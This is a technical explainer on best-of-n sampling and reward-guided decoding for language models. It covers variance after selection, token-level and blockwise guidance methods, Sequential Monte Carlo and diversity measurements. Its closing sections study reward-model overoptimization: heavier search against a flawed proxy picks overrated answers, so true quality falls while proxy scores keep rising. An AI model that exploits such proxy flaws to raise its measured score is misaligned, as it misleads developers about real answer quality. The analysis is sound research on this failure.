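Take one prompt, and suppose that proxy reward P and true reward T are jointly normal across the reference answers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation ρ. Then

T = ρP + √(1 − ρ²)·ε

where ε is a standard normal variable independent of P. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the corresponding formula for expected true reward when the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise. In that model ρ² is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true reward.

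Best-of-n looks only at P, so it changes the distribution of P and leaves ε alone. The variance of true reward after selection is therefore

Var(selected T) = ρ²·Var(selected P) + 1 − ρ²

With ρ = 0.7 and n = 16, the variance of true reward is 0.49 × 0.295 + 0.51 = 0.65. This is a 35% reduction, compared with 71% for proxy reward. The average proxy reward rises by 1.77, and the average true reward rises by 0.7 times as much, or 1.24.

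The variance of true reward cannot fall below 1 − ρ², so with ρ = 0.7, even unlimited search leaves a variance of 0.51. Halving the variance with sixteen candidates requires a correlation of at least 0.84. A developer who sees the proxy scores of selected answers converge could easily overestimate how consistent their quality is.

The relevant correlation is among answers to the same prompt. A correlation calculated over a mixture of prompts could be high merely because the reward model gives higher scores to answers to easy prompts, which does not help select between candidate answers to the same prompt.

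If the program sampled from the tilted distribution of P instead, the selected P would still have a variance of 1 and, by the formula, so would T. The normal model implies that average true reward rises with average proxy reward for any positive ρ, but Gao and colleagues found that true reward, represented in their experiments by a larger reward model, eventually fell. The formula is therefore useful for moderate search, but when n is large, errors in the upper tail can make the variance of true reward differ from what the formula gives.

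### The gain is larger where rewards vary more

The spread of the reference model's rewards also determines how much search can raise them. For normal rewards the average after selection is

μ + σ·E(n)

where E(n) is the expected largest of n standard normal draws. A table from the University of Washington gives 0.56 for n = 2, 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.42 for n = 8, and the formula of Balakrishnan and colleagues gives 1.77 for n = 16. If one prompt has twice the standard deviation of another, it gains twice as much from the same number of candidates. If all answers to a prompt are equally good, search cannot improve them.

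The average gain in true reward is ρσE(n), where σ here is the standard deviation of the true reward. This gain does not depend on the reward model's units.

Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, derives the upper bound E(n) ≤ √(2 ln n), which does not require the draws to be independent. The bound therefore also covers candidates that share an opening passage, provided each candidate's reward has the same normal distribution. For sixteen candidates the bound is 2.35, while E(16) is 1.77 for independent draws.

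The shrinking variance also helps explain why additional search has diminishing returns. Taking the best of four samples raises the average reward by 1.03σ and reduces the standard deviation to 0.70σ. Taking the best of four of these winners, which gives the best of sixteen samples, adds only 0.74σ.

Li and colleagues use the formula to predict the result of a large search from a small one. They calculate the mean and variance of the highest-scoring part of a small sample, then find the normal curve whose upper tail has the same mean and variance. The μ and σ of this curve describe the tail and may differ from the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards. With m pilot samples, the error in the predicted average is of order √(ln n / m) when n is large, so predicting the result of a larger search takes little compute compared with running it.

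They propose using such predictions to divide a budget between prompts. Suppose two prompts have normal rewards with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, and the program can generate 32 candidates in total. Giving each prompt 16 candidates raises the average reward by 1.77 per prompt. Giving 8 to the less variable prompt and 24 to the other raises it by 1.82.

### Selection does not remove variance between prompts

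By the law of total variance, the pooled variance of rewards on a benchmark is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the average reward across prompts. Best-of-n directly affects only the variance within prompts.

Suppose that rewards are normally distributed with variance 1 within every prompt, and that the prompt averages also have variance 1, so the total variance is 2. Choosing the best of sixteen candidates per prompt reduces the variance within prompts to 0.29. It also raises every prompt average by the same 1.77, so the variance between prompts remains 1. The total variance falls only to 1.29, and differences between prompts account for 77% of it, up from half.

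When some prompts have more variable rewards than others, best-of-n also pushes the prompts' average rewards apart. Suppose the two earlier prompts, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, both start with an average reward of 0.

| Candidates per prompt | Average variance within prompts | Variance between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 2.63 | 2.78 |

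With 1,000 candidates, each prompt's rewards are far more consistent than before, yet the total variance has more than doubled.

Pooled variance is even less informative for right-or-wrong rewards, because it depends only on overall accuracy. If the accuracy is s, the variance is s(1 − s). Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran best-of-n with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and an imperfect reward model. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Although accuracy fell on both, the pooled variance rose from 0.16 to 0.20 on GSM8K and fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on BigBench-Hard, because nearly all the BigBench-Hard answers were wrong.

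### Selecting and averaging

When answers can be averaged, averaging is a more reliable way to reduce variance than selecting the best one. The average of n independent draws from any distribution with finite variance has 1/n of the original variance. With sixteen normal draws, averaging reduces the variance to 0.06 of its original value, compared with 0.29 for selecting the largest. But averaging doesn't change the mean, while selecting the largest raises it by 1.77 standard deviations.

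Hägele and colleagues measured the effect of averaging answers from o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of scientific reasoning. They collected 320 attempts at each question, in which the model gave a probability for each option. They divided the attempts into ten non-overlapping groups, averaged the probabilities within each group, and compared the ten averages to see how much the combined answer still varied. As the group size increased to 32 attempts, the variance fell approximately as one over the group size, as theory predicts, and the bias did not change.

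Averaging over many attempts makes a model converge on its typical answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a model's attempts give the right option an average probability of 40% and one wrong option 60%. The average over a large group of attempts will almost always favour the wrong option. Best-of-n could return either option nearly every time, depending on which one the reward model scores higher.

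Averaging also requires outputs that a program can combine, such as numbers or probabilities over fixed options. A program can't average sixteen essays in the same way, but best-of-n only needs a score for each. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging several attempts is impractical when a model acts in the world, because it usually cannot return to the starting state and try again. Best-of-n has the same problem if the program must carry out each candidate action before scoring it.

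## Guiding the text while it is being written

Best-of-n generates every candidate in full before comparing them, even those that go wrong in the first sentence, and the user sees nothing until all n are complete. Reward-guided decoding scores unfinished text, so the program can drop a bad opening and continue only from a good one.

Early choices also compound. Suppose an answer consists of four blocks of text, each good with probability ½, and a scorer can recognise a good block. All four blocks are good in one answer out of sixteen, so best-of-4, which generates sixteen blocks in total, finds such an answer 23% of the time. If the program uses the same sixteen blocks to draw four versions of each block and keeps a good one whenever there is one, each block is good with probability 15/16, and all four are good 77% of the time.

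In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) compare token-level guidance with filtering complete answers in terms of coverage. Even if the desired distribution never makes any token more than twice as likely as the reference model does, it can make a whole answer of H tokens 2ᴴ times as likely. Drawing complete answers and accepting or rejecting them may then take exponentially many draws, while token-level guidance takes time roughly proportional to H. This speedup depends on exact scores for partial answers, which usually take too much computation to obtain.

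### The ideal rule for the next token

The tilted distribution gives each complete answer y the probability p(y)e^(r(y)/β)/Z. Adding this up over every answer that begins with the fragment y₁…yₜ gives

p(y₁…yₜ) V(y₁…yₜ) / Z

where V(y₁…yₜ) is the average of e^(r/β) over the completions that the reference model would write. Dividing by the same expression for the fragment without its last token gives the probability of that token:

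q(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) = p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) × V(y₁…yₜ) / V(y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so a program can multiply each token's reference probability by V, rescale the results to sum to one, and draw the next token. If V is exact, the finished answers follow the tilted distribution.

In a two-step example of the rule, the reference model first writes A or B, then 1 or 2, always with equal probability. The four answers have rewards of 0, 3, 1 and 2, and β is 1.44, so each extra point of reward doubles an answer's weight.

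| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Ideal rule | Average-reward rule | Immediate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 25% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| A2 | 3 | 25% | 53.3% | 44.4% | 29.6% |
| B1 | 1 | 25% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 22.2% |
| B2 | 2 | 25% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Average reward | | 1.50 | 2.27 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| Reward variance | | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

After A, the weights of the two endings are 1 and 8, which average 4.5. After B, they are 2 and 4, which average 3. The ideal rule therefore picks A with probability 4.5/7.5, or 60%, and then picks ending 2 with probability 8/9, so it produces A2 with probability 53.3%. Tilting the four complete answers directly gives A2 the same probability, 8/15.

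The average-reward rule exponentiates the average reward of the completions instead of averaging the exponentials of their rewards. Both openings lead to an average reward of 1.5, so this rule weights them equally and finds A2 less often than averaging the exponentials would.

For the last column, suppose a reward model scores fragment A at 0 and fragment B at 1, perhaps because B is a more polite opening. Weighting the first token by these scores makes B twice as likely as A, although the best answer starts with A. A greedy program, which always takes the highest-scoring option, would write B2 every time.

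Guiding with immediate scores produces the lowest average reward and the lowest variance of the three guided columns. The greedy program has no variance and never finds the best answer. A fall in reward variance therefore does not show that the guidance is good.

On the reward scale, the ideal score for a fragment is β log V. It lies between the average and the highest reward of the fragment's completions, approaching the average when β is large and the highest when β is small. For A it is 2.17, between an average of 1.5 and a maximum of 3. Practical methods differ mainly in which of these quantities they try to estimate.

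### Scoring one token at a time

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, apply an ordinary reward model directly to fragments. At each step, the program takes the k most probable next tokens, appends each one to the text so far, and computes

score(v) = LM(v) + w × r(text so far + v)

where LM(v) is the language model's own score for token v and w sets the strength of the guidance. The greedy version keeps the token with the highest score. The stochastic version draws a token with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is a temperature. With w at zero, both reduce to ordinary decoding from the top k tokens.

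Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS with a LLaMA-7B model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Greedy ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This was a gain of about 1.1 points over a baseline of 5.7, and the percentage means little because the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary. On 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as highly as greedy decoding in 64% of cases and at least as highly as ordinary top-k sampling in 54%.

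The average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. The same reward model steered the text and scored the result, so a gap between proxy and true reward cannot explain the fall. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a large w favours short-term reward over the coherence of the whole text. In the example, the high score for B similarly led the search away from the best answer.

ARGS also raised lexical diversity from 0.619 to 0.670, measured by multiplying the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences within a single answer. Repetition lowers this score, and greedy decoding often produces repetitive text. In one of the paper's examples, a greedily decoded answer asked a user planning a Christmas light show the same question about strings of lights three times.

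A greedy baseline cannot show whether guidance reduces sampling variance. Greedy decoding and greedy ARGS each return the same text every time, so repeated answers to a prompt have zero reward variance and zero diversity under both. A proper test would sample many answers per prompt from the guided and unguided models at the same settings.

The closest comparison in the ARGS results is between stochastic ARGS and top-k sampling, both at a temperature of 0.7. Stochastic ARGS had a higher average reward, 6.56 against 5.48, and a slightly lower diversity score, 0.772 against 0.783. However, ARGS chose from 10 tokens and top-k sampling from 40. The diversity score also does not measure how much one answer differs from another.

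### Learned prefix scores and blocks of text

A prefix score estimates the reward that an unfinished text will earn once completed. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a separate model to predict the average reward of the reference model's completions. They use two training methods. CD-FUDGE, named after an earlier method, takes complete answers written by the reference model and fits the prediction at every point in an answer to that answer's final reward. CD-Q fits the prediction for a fragment to the weighted average of the predictions for its one-token extensions, and uses actual rewards only at the end of the text.

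Token-level guidance multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV*), where V* is the predicted average reward and λ sets the strength of the guidance. This is the average-reward rule from the table. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for an objective that weighs reward against KL divergence separately at each token. They note that this objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole answers.

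The blockwise version works more like best-of-n. The program draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats until the answer ends. This is the same as best-of-K if one block covers the whole answer, and the same as plain sampling if K is one. The user waits for only one block before text starts to appear.

The following table compares the methods for an answer of 128 tokens, with ten candidates at each choice and blocks of 32 tokens. The last column gives the largest factor by which selection can raise an answer's probability.

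| Method | Tokens generated | Texts scored | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 128 | 0 | 1 |
| Token-level guidance | 128 | 1,280 | depends on w |
| Blockwise best-of-10 | 1,280 | 40 | 10,000 |
| Best-of-10 | 1,280 | 10 | 10 |

Token-level guidance generates no more text than plain sampling, because the language model computes the probabilities of all candidate tokens at once. Almost all of its extra computation is scoring. Blockwise search generates as much text as best-of-n with the same number of candidates but selects much more strongly, because each block can multiply a response's probability by up to ten. Mudgal and colleagues bound its KL divergence by the best-of-K formula times the number of blocks. For the four blocks here, the bound is 5.6 nats, compared with 1.4 for best-of-10. A developer who wants a moderate shift can therefore use far fewer candidates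 with blockwise search than with best-of-n.

In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward. Blockwise search with six candidates matched best-of-50 in length and KL divergence. The bound makes this plausible, since it allows 2.88 nats for three blocks with six candidates each and 2.93 nats for best-of-50.

Length is an unusually easy reward to predict from a partial response. When Mudgal and colleagues tried to improve helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise search raised the win rate substantially but did not match best-of-K at the same KL divergence. The same was true for summaries. Token-level control did little for helpfulness and harmlessness, and smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off.

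Inaccurate prefix scores probably explain part of the shortfall. On pairs of complete answers from the test set, the prefix scorers picked the preferred answer about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Picking the highest of several noisy predictions favours overestimates. In the length experiment, CD-FUDGE made noisier predictions than CD-Q and did worse in blockwise search. However, a CD-Q scorer trained for one small PaLM 2 model guided two larger ones without retraining and performed about as well as best-of-K.

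### Spending more of the search at the start

The number of candidates can vary from block to block. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaSearch, which uses most of a fixed budget of candidates on the opening. For example, it can draw 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates for four successive blocks instead of 3 for each.

They chose this schedule after measuring how much the candidates' scores varied at each position on 50 HH-RLHF prompts. The variance fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% by the fourth, so the standard deviation in the fourth block was at most about half that in the first. If the scores are normally distributed, the gain from search is proportional to their standard deviation, so with the same number of candidates the gain is about twice as large in the first block as in the fourth.

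Quamar and colleagues tested AdaSearch on eight language models and four datasets. Their main comparison was with best-of-30, which they count as using the same compute budget. AdaSearch had the higher win rate against unguided answers in 31 of the 32 cases. On HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, Llama-2-7B reached 85.0% with AdaSearch and 79.7% with best-of-30. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B reached 77.2% with AdaSearch and 53.7% with best-of-30. The exception was Pythia-6.9B on GSM8K, which reached 19.1% with AdaSearch and 21.7% with best-of-30.

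The first block offers the widest choice, but searching hardest there has a drawback, because early fragments are the hardest to judge. In the same study, the correlation between a partial answer's score and its final score rose steadily as the text grew.

### Reward models and unfinished text

In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection to scoring fragments with an ordinary reward model. They prove that a reward model trained only on complete answers may give fragments arbitrary scores, because the training loss compares complete answers and doesn't constrain the scores of their beginnings. For example, a model that gives every fragment zero and every complete answer its correct reward fits the training data perfectly, but it would give no guidance in choosing any token except the last.

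The theorem describes the worst case that training permits, and actual reward models do better. The gains from ARGS and the correlations in the AdaSearch study both imply that fragment scores carry some information, but nothing in the training ensures this. In a test on English-to-German translation, Rashid and colleagues found that ARGS lowered the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4. A reward model trained on fragments raised it to 33.2. The standard errors were about 3.5, so these differences are uncertain.

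That reward model is part of Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS. They cut both answers in each preference pair to the same length and train the reward model to prefer the beginning of the better answer. With enough data, the difference between two fragments' scores reflects how likely an answer starting with one is to beat an answer starting with the other. They prove that each next-token probability is proportional to a ratio of two tilted distributions, one over fragments that include the new token and one over fragments that stop just before it. The guided answers therefore still do not follow a single tilted distribution.

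In their results, training on fragments does better than ARGS, but not always better than best-of-n. The table gives average rewards over 100 answers, scored by a reward model trained on complete answers, with standard errors mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
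| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

GPT-4's judgements showed the same pattern. It rated PARGS higher than best-of-10 on 55% of the summaries, but rated best-of-10 higher on 53% of the dialogue prompts and 52% of the prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. PARGS can need much less computation than best-of-10. With a Llama-2-7B language model and a reward model about a twentieth of its size, PARGS added 47% to the computation per token, while best-of-10 added 900%. With the smaller GPT-2 Large as the language model, scoring took more than four times as much computation as generation.

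### Scoring a fragment by its best completion

A year later, in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, most of the same researchers pointed out that the score PARGS gives a fragment depends on which completions happen to be in the training data (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025). If the data contain one winning answer and two losing answers that start with the same words, PARGS may give those words a low score even if they lead to the best possible answer.

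They make a similar criticism of Controlled Decoding. Suppose one opening leads with equal probability to an answer worth 6 or one worth −6, and another always leads to an answer worth 4. The average-reward rule scores the openings at 0 and 4 and ranks the second higher, even though the best answer begins with the first.

FaRMA scores a partial answer by the reward of its best completion. Checking every completion is impossible, so FaRMA trains its reward model to make each partial answer's score equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. Training alternates between enforcing this condition and the usual comparison of complete answers. The model scores all possible next tokens in a single call instead of one call per candidate.

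On summaries, FaRMA averaged a reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS, 1.15 for Controlled Decoding and 0.98 for the reference model. It used 107 model calls per answer and took 5 minutes to generate the test answers, while ARGS used 657 calls per answer and took 32 minutes. Unguided sampling took 2 minutes. Khanov and colleagues had reported that ARGS increased generation time by a factor of only 1.9, but their reward models were much smaller than the language model, whereas here the two were the same size.

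The best-completion score ignores how unlikely the best completion is, so it suits a program meant to find the highest reward better than one meant to sample from the tilted distribution. In the example with rewards of 6, −6 and 4, the ideal rule for the tilted distribution favors the risky opening only if β is below about 3. With a larger β, staying close to the reference model matters more, and the certain 4 is the better choice. The best-completion score also makes the result depend heavily on the reward model's highest scores.

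### Rewards built from token probabilities

Another approach is to build the reward from token-level terms. Autoregressive reward models do this with a language model's next-token probabilities. The DPO formula provides one such reward, β log [q(y)/p(y)] plus a constant for each prompt, where q is the DPO-trained model and p is the model before that training. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per token, and adding up the terms so far gives a score for any partial text.

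For such scores, let the value of a fragment be q(fragment)/p(fragment). The average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by p, equals the fragment's own value, because the next-token probabilities under q sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when values are consistent in this way, token-level guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution of some reward. That reward may be slightly wrong, but the error does not grow with the length of the text. A prefix scorer fitted by regression has no such guarantee.

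*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses the DPO ratio q/p to guide the DPO-trained model itself. At each step, the program discards tokens whose probability under that model is below a set fraction of the most probable token's, then picks the remaining token with the highest ratio. Without the filter, a tiny absolute change in the probability of a very rare token could produce a huge ratio, and the text would degenerate.

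Berdoz and colleagues tested their method with four language models on six preference datasets, and it had the highest average reward in all 24 cases. With one Llama model on UltraFeedback, it scored 2.21, compared with 0.68 for greedy decoding from the DPO-trained model and 0.85 for best-of-2, which needs about the same computation. Emulated fine-tuning, in which the ratio between a pair of models guides a third model, scored 1.04. They place GenARM, which also guides a frozen model with token-level rewards, in the same family. Because their method is greedy, it gives one answer per prompt, so its rewards don't measure sampling variance.

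### Small errors, long answers and backtracking

Even small errors in prefix scores can badly distort the distribution of long texts. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three tokens, a, b and c, that are always equally likely. An answer is acceptable if it contains no c, so a perfect program would choose between a and b with equal probability. If the prefix scorer overestimates V by 10% whenever the last token is a, the program chooses a over b 52.4% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, it writes 524 a's on average instead of 500, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations.

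Even an accurate scorer can fail to guide the text if its scores also lag by one token. When the score for a fragment reflects every token except the newest, it cannot help the program choose that token, so the program samples from the reference model as if there were no guidance. The score at the next step shows whether the choice was good, but a program that cannot go back and change earlier tokens cannot use that information.

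Rohatgi and colleagues therefore allow the program to delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, takes a random walk over fragments. At each step, it stays where it is with probability ½. Otherwise, it chooses among these moves in proportion to their weights:

- adding token v, with weight p(v | fragment) × V̂(fragment + v)
- deleting the last token, with weight V̂(fragment).

Here V̂ is the imperfect estimate of V. For complete answers, the program uses the exact value, e^(r/β).

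The weights make errors in the intermediate scores cancel. Let N(y) be the total weight of all moves from fragment y. In the long run, the walk is at y with probability proportional to p(y)N(y), because the flow from y to y + v is then p(y)p(v | y)V̂(y + v), which equals the flow back. A complete answer has only one move, deleting its last token, so its N is e^(r/β). The walk therefore visits complete answers in proportion to p(y)e^(r/β), which is the tilted distribution. Errors in V̂ on incomplete answers slow the walk but do not change this distribution.

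The number of steps VGB needs for this guarantee grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴ for an answer of H tokens, if every V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The walk may still stop at an unfinished text and have to be repeated, which brings the total to about H³ steps, though a refinement can reduce this to H². For 1,000 tokens, H² is a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary generation. VGB also does not correct errors in the reward model's scores for complete answers, because it reproduces the tilted distribution of whatever reward it receives.

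In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete answer, which saves time but can bias the result. They used a small Qwen model to write test cases for a Python function and compared the length distribution of the valid ones with the correct distribution. The error was 70 for VGB and 92 for token-level guidance without backtracking. When the model had to write sentences without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged the VGB sentences more coherent than those from the usual method of blocking forbidden tokens.

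### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of unfinished texts, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. The reference model extends each particle by a token or a block.
2. The program gives each particle the weight V̂(new text)/V̂(old text).
3. It draws a new population of the same size, with replacement, in proportion to the weights.

Promising texts tend to be copied, with each copy continuing separately, and weak ones tend to be dropped. At the last step, the program replaces V̂(new text) with the actual e^(r/β). Multiplying the weights along a complete answer cancels the intermediate estimates and leaves a quantity proportional to e^(r/β), so with enough particles the answers follow the tilted distribution. Blockwise best-of-K instead keeps only the top-scoring candidate at each step, relying entirely on that score. Rashid and colleagues (2024) cite a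 "twisted" version of the particle method, by Zhao and colleagues, as a way to approximate the sums over completions that make exact guidance intractable.

Resampling reduces diversity because it duplicates particles with high weights. Suppose that one of sixteen particles has half of the total weight and the others share the rest equally. The next population will contain eight copies of that particle on average. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. In this example it is 3.75, compared with 16 if all the weights were equal.

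Repeated resampling accumulates copies even if the weights are always equal. With 16 particles, any two in the new population come from the same parent with probability 1/16, so after 20 rounds they share an ancestor with probability 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or 72%. Unequal weights speed this up. The final population may therefore consist of many endings to the same opening. Programs often limit this loss of variety by resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold.

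Shared ancestry matters most when a user wants several answers from one run. If the program returns one answer per run, each run starts with new openings, and answers from different runs can still differ widely. Anyone measuring diversity must therefore specify whether the answers come from one run or several.

In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the language model's internal state just before each token choice and generate a batch of complete answers. They then shift the average noise towards the values that earned high rewards and repeat the process. They don't fix the opening of an answer, because they think doing so reduces diversity. They report that rewards rise faster with the number of generated answers than under best-of-n.

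### What guidance did to diversity

The most direct evidence comes from comparing repeated answers to the same prompt. In both their papers, Rashid and colleagues generated ten answers per prompt and compared every pair with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. Identical texts score 1, so a lower score means more diversity.

| Method | UltraFeedback (2024) | Summaries (2025) | Dialogue (2025) |
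|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided top-k sampling | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| PARGS | 0.20 | – | – |
| FaRMA | – | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| CARDS | – | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Token-level guidance with PARGS and FaRMA left diversity about the same or slightly higher. Guidance can raise diversity when the reference model strongly favours one option. For example, if the model gives two tokens odds of nine to one and the reward favours the rarer one by a factor of nine, the guided odds are even.

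CARDS works on segments of text, resampling them until one is acceptable. Its dialogue answers were nearly identical to one another, with an average reward of 1.92, compared with 1.80 for FaRMA. The scores do not separate the effect of selecting segments from that of other choices in CARDS, such as where it divides the text, so they do not show that selection always has this effect.

AdaSearch reduced diversity slightly on another measure, the share of distinct two-word sequences across a set of answers. With DeepSeek-7B on harmful questions, the share was 0.74 for unguided answers, 0.77 for best-of-30 and 0.70 for AdaSearch. AdaSearch also had the lowest share on film reviews and mathematics problems, but it was only 0.01 below best-of-30. The measure partly reflects how much phrasing the answers have in common even though they respond to different prompts.

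Rohatgi and colleagues tested accuracy and diversity together, using a small language model trained on strings of balanced brackets. Each method had to complete an unusual opening, and diversity was the number of different correct completions it found. They compared VGB with blockwise best-of-n and blockwise rejection sampling, using blocks of 1 to 16 tokens and up to 32 candidates. No setting of either blockwise method beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity.

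## Why more search can make answers worse

The candidate with the highest proxy reward tends to be good, but it also tends to be overrated. Suppose sixteen answers are equally good and the reward model scores each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The top score then exceeds the answer's true value by 1.77 on average. With 1,000 equally good candidates, the average excess rises to 3.24, but the chosen answer is no better. Khalaf and colleagues compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated the item's value.

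Search can improve true reward even when the proxy overrates the winner. In the normal model used earlier for true and proxy reward, true reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in proxy reward. If true reward and error both have variance 1, best-of-16 raises the average proxy reward by 2.50 and the average true reward by 1.25. Best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.58 and 2.29. Half of each proxy gain is error, but true reward keeps rising with n. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for independent errors with any distribution, provided the errors are small and bounded.

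Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so errors that preserve the order do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a constant added to every true reward, and *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any strictly increasing transformation. True reward therefore declines only if ranking errors become more common or more serious near the top of the scale.

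### A rare flaw with the highest score

Wahi gives an example with five possible answers. The reward model scores the three common answers almost correctly but greatly overrates two rare ones.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

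This reward model would do well in an ordinary test. When two draws from the reference model give different answers, it ranks them correctly 94% of the time. But the best-of-n formula gives an average true reward of

0.1 + 0.3(0.995)ⁿ + 0.5(0.96)ⁿ − 0.4(0.8)ⁿ − 0.5(0.5)ⁿ

which rises and then falls:

| n | Chance of c | Chance of d | Chance of e | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
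| 1 | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 44% | 13% | 2.0% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 55% | 24% | 3.9% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 49% | 40% | 7.7% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 7.3% | 65% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | under 0.01% | 28% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With up to eight candidates, search mostly replaces the poor answer a with the best answer, c. Larger pools increasingly contain d or e, which have higher proxy rewards than c. With 87 or more candidates, best-of-n gives worse answers on average than a single draw from the reference model. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer can't detect the turning point from the scores alone.

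The tilted distribution has the same weakness. In Wahi's calculation, its average true reward rises to a peak of about 0.67 as β falls, then drops to 0.40 at β = 0.05.

### Measuring the decline

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the decline depends on the reward model and the optimisation method. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then took a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on human demonstrations, optimised it against each proxy using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the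 gold score.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and gold scores shifted so that the reference model averages zero, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient in the tilted distribution. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates. At 60,000 candidates, it is a third below its peak.

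Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fitted at up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a close fit to the data used to choose it. They calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve is in effect a function of the number of candidates, n. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the reference model.

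Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and a weaker decline, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. More training comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size performed little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave no improvement, but using 8,000 different comparisons clearly helped.

Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one did not make the decline worse. Its answers started at a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

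### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n against the same proxy

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with the logarithm of n, because every answer still comes from the reference model. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the model the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

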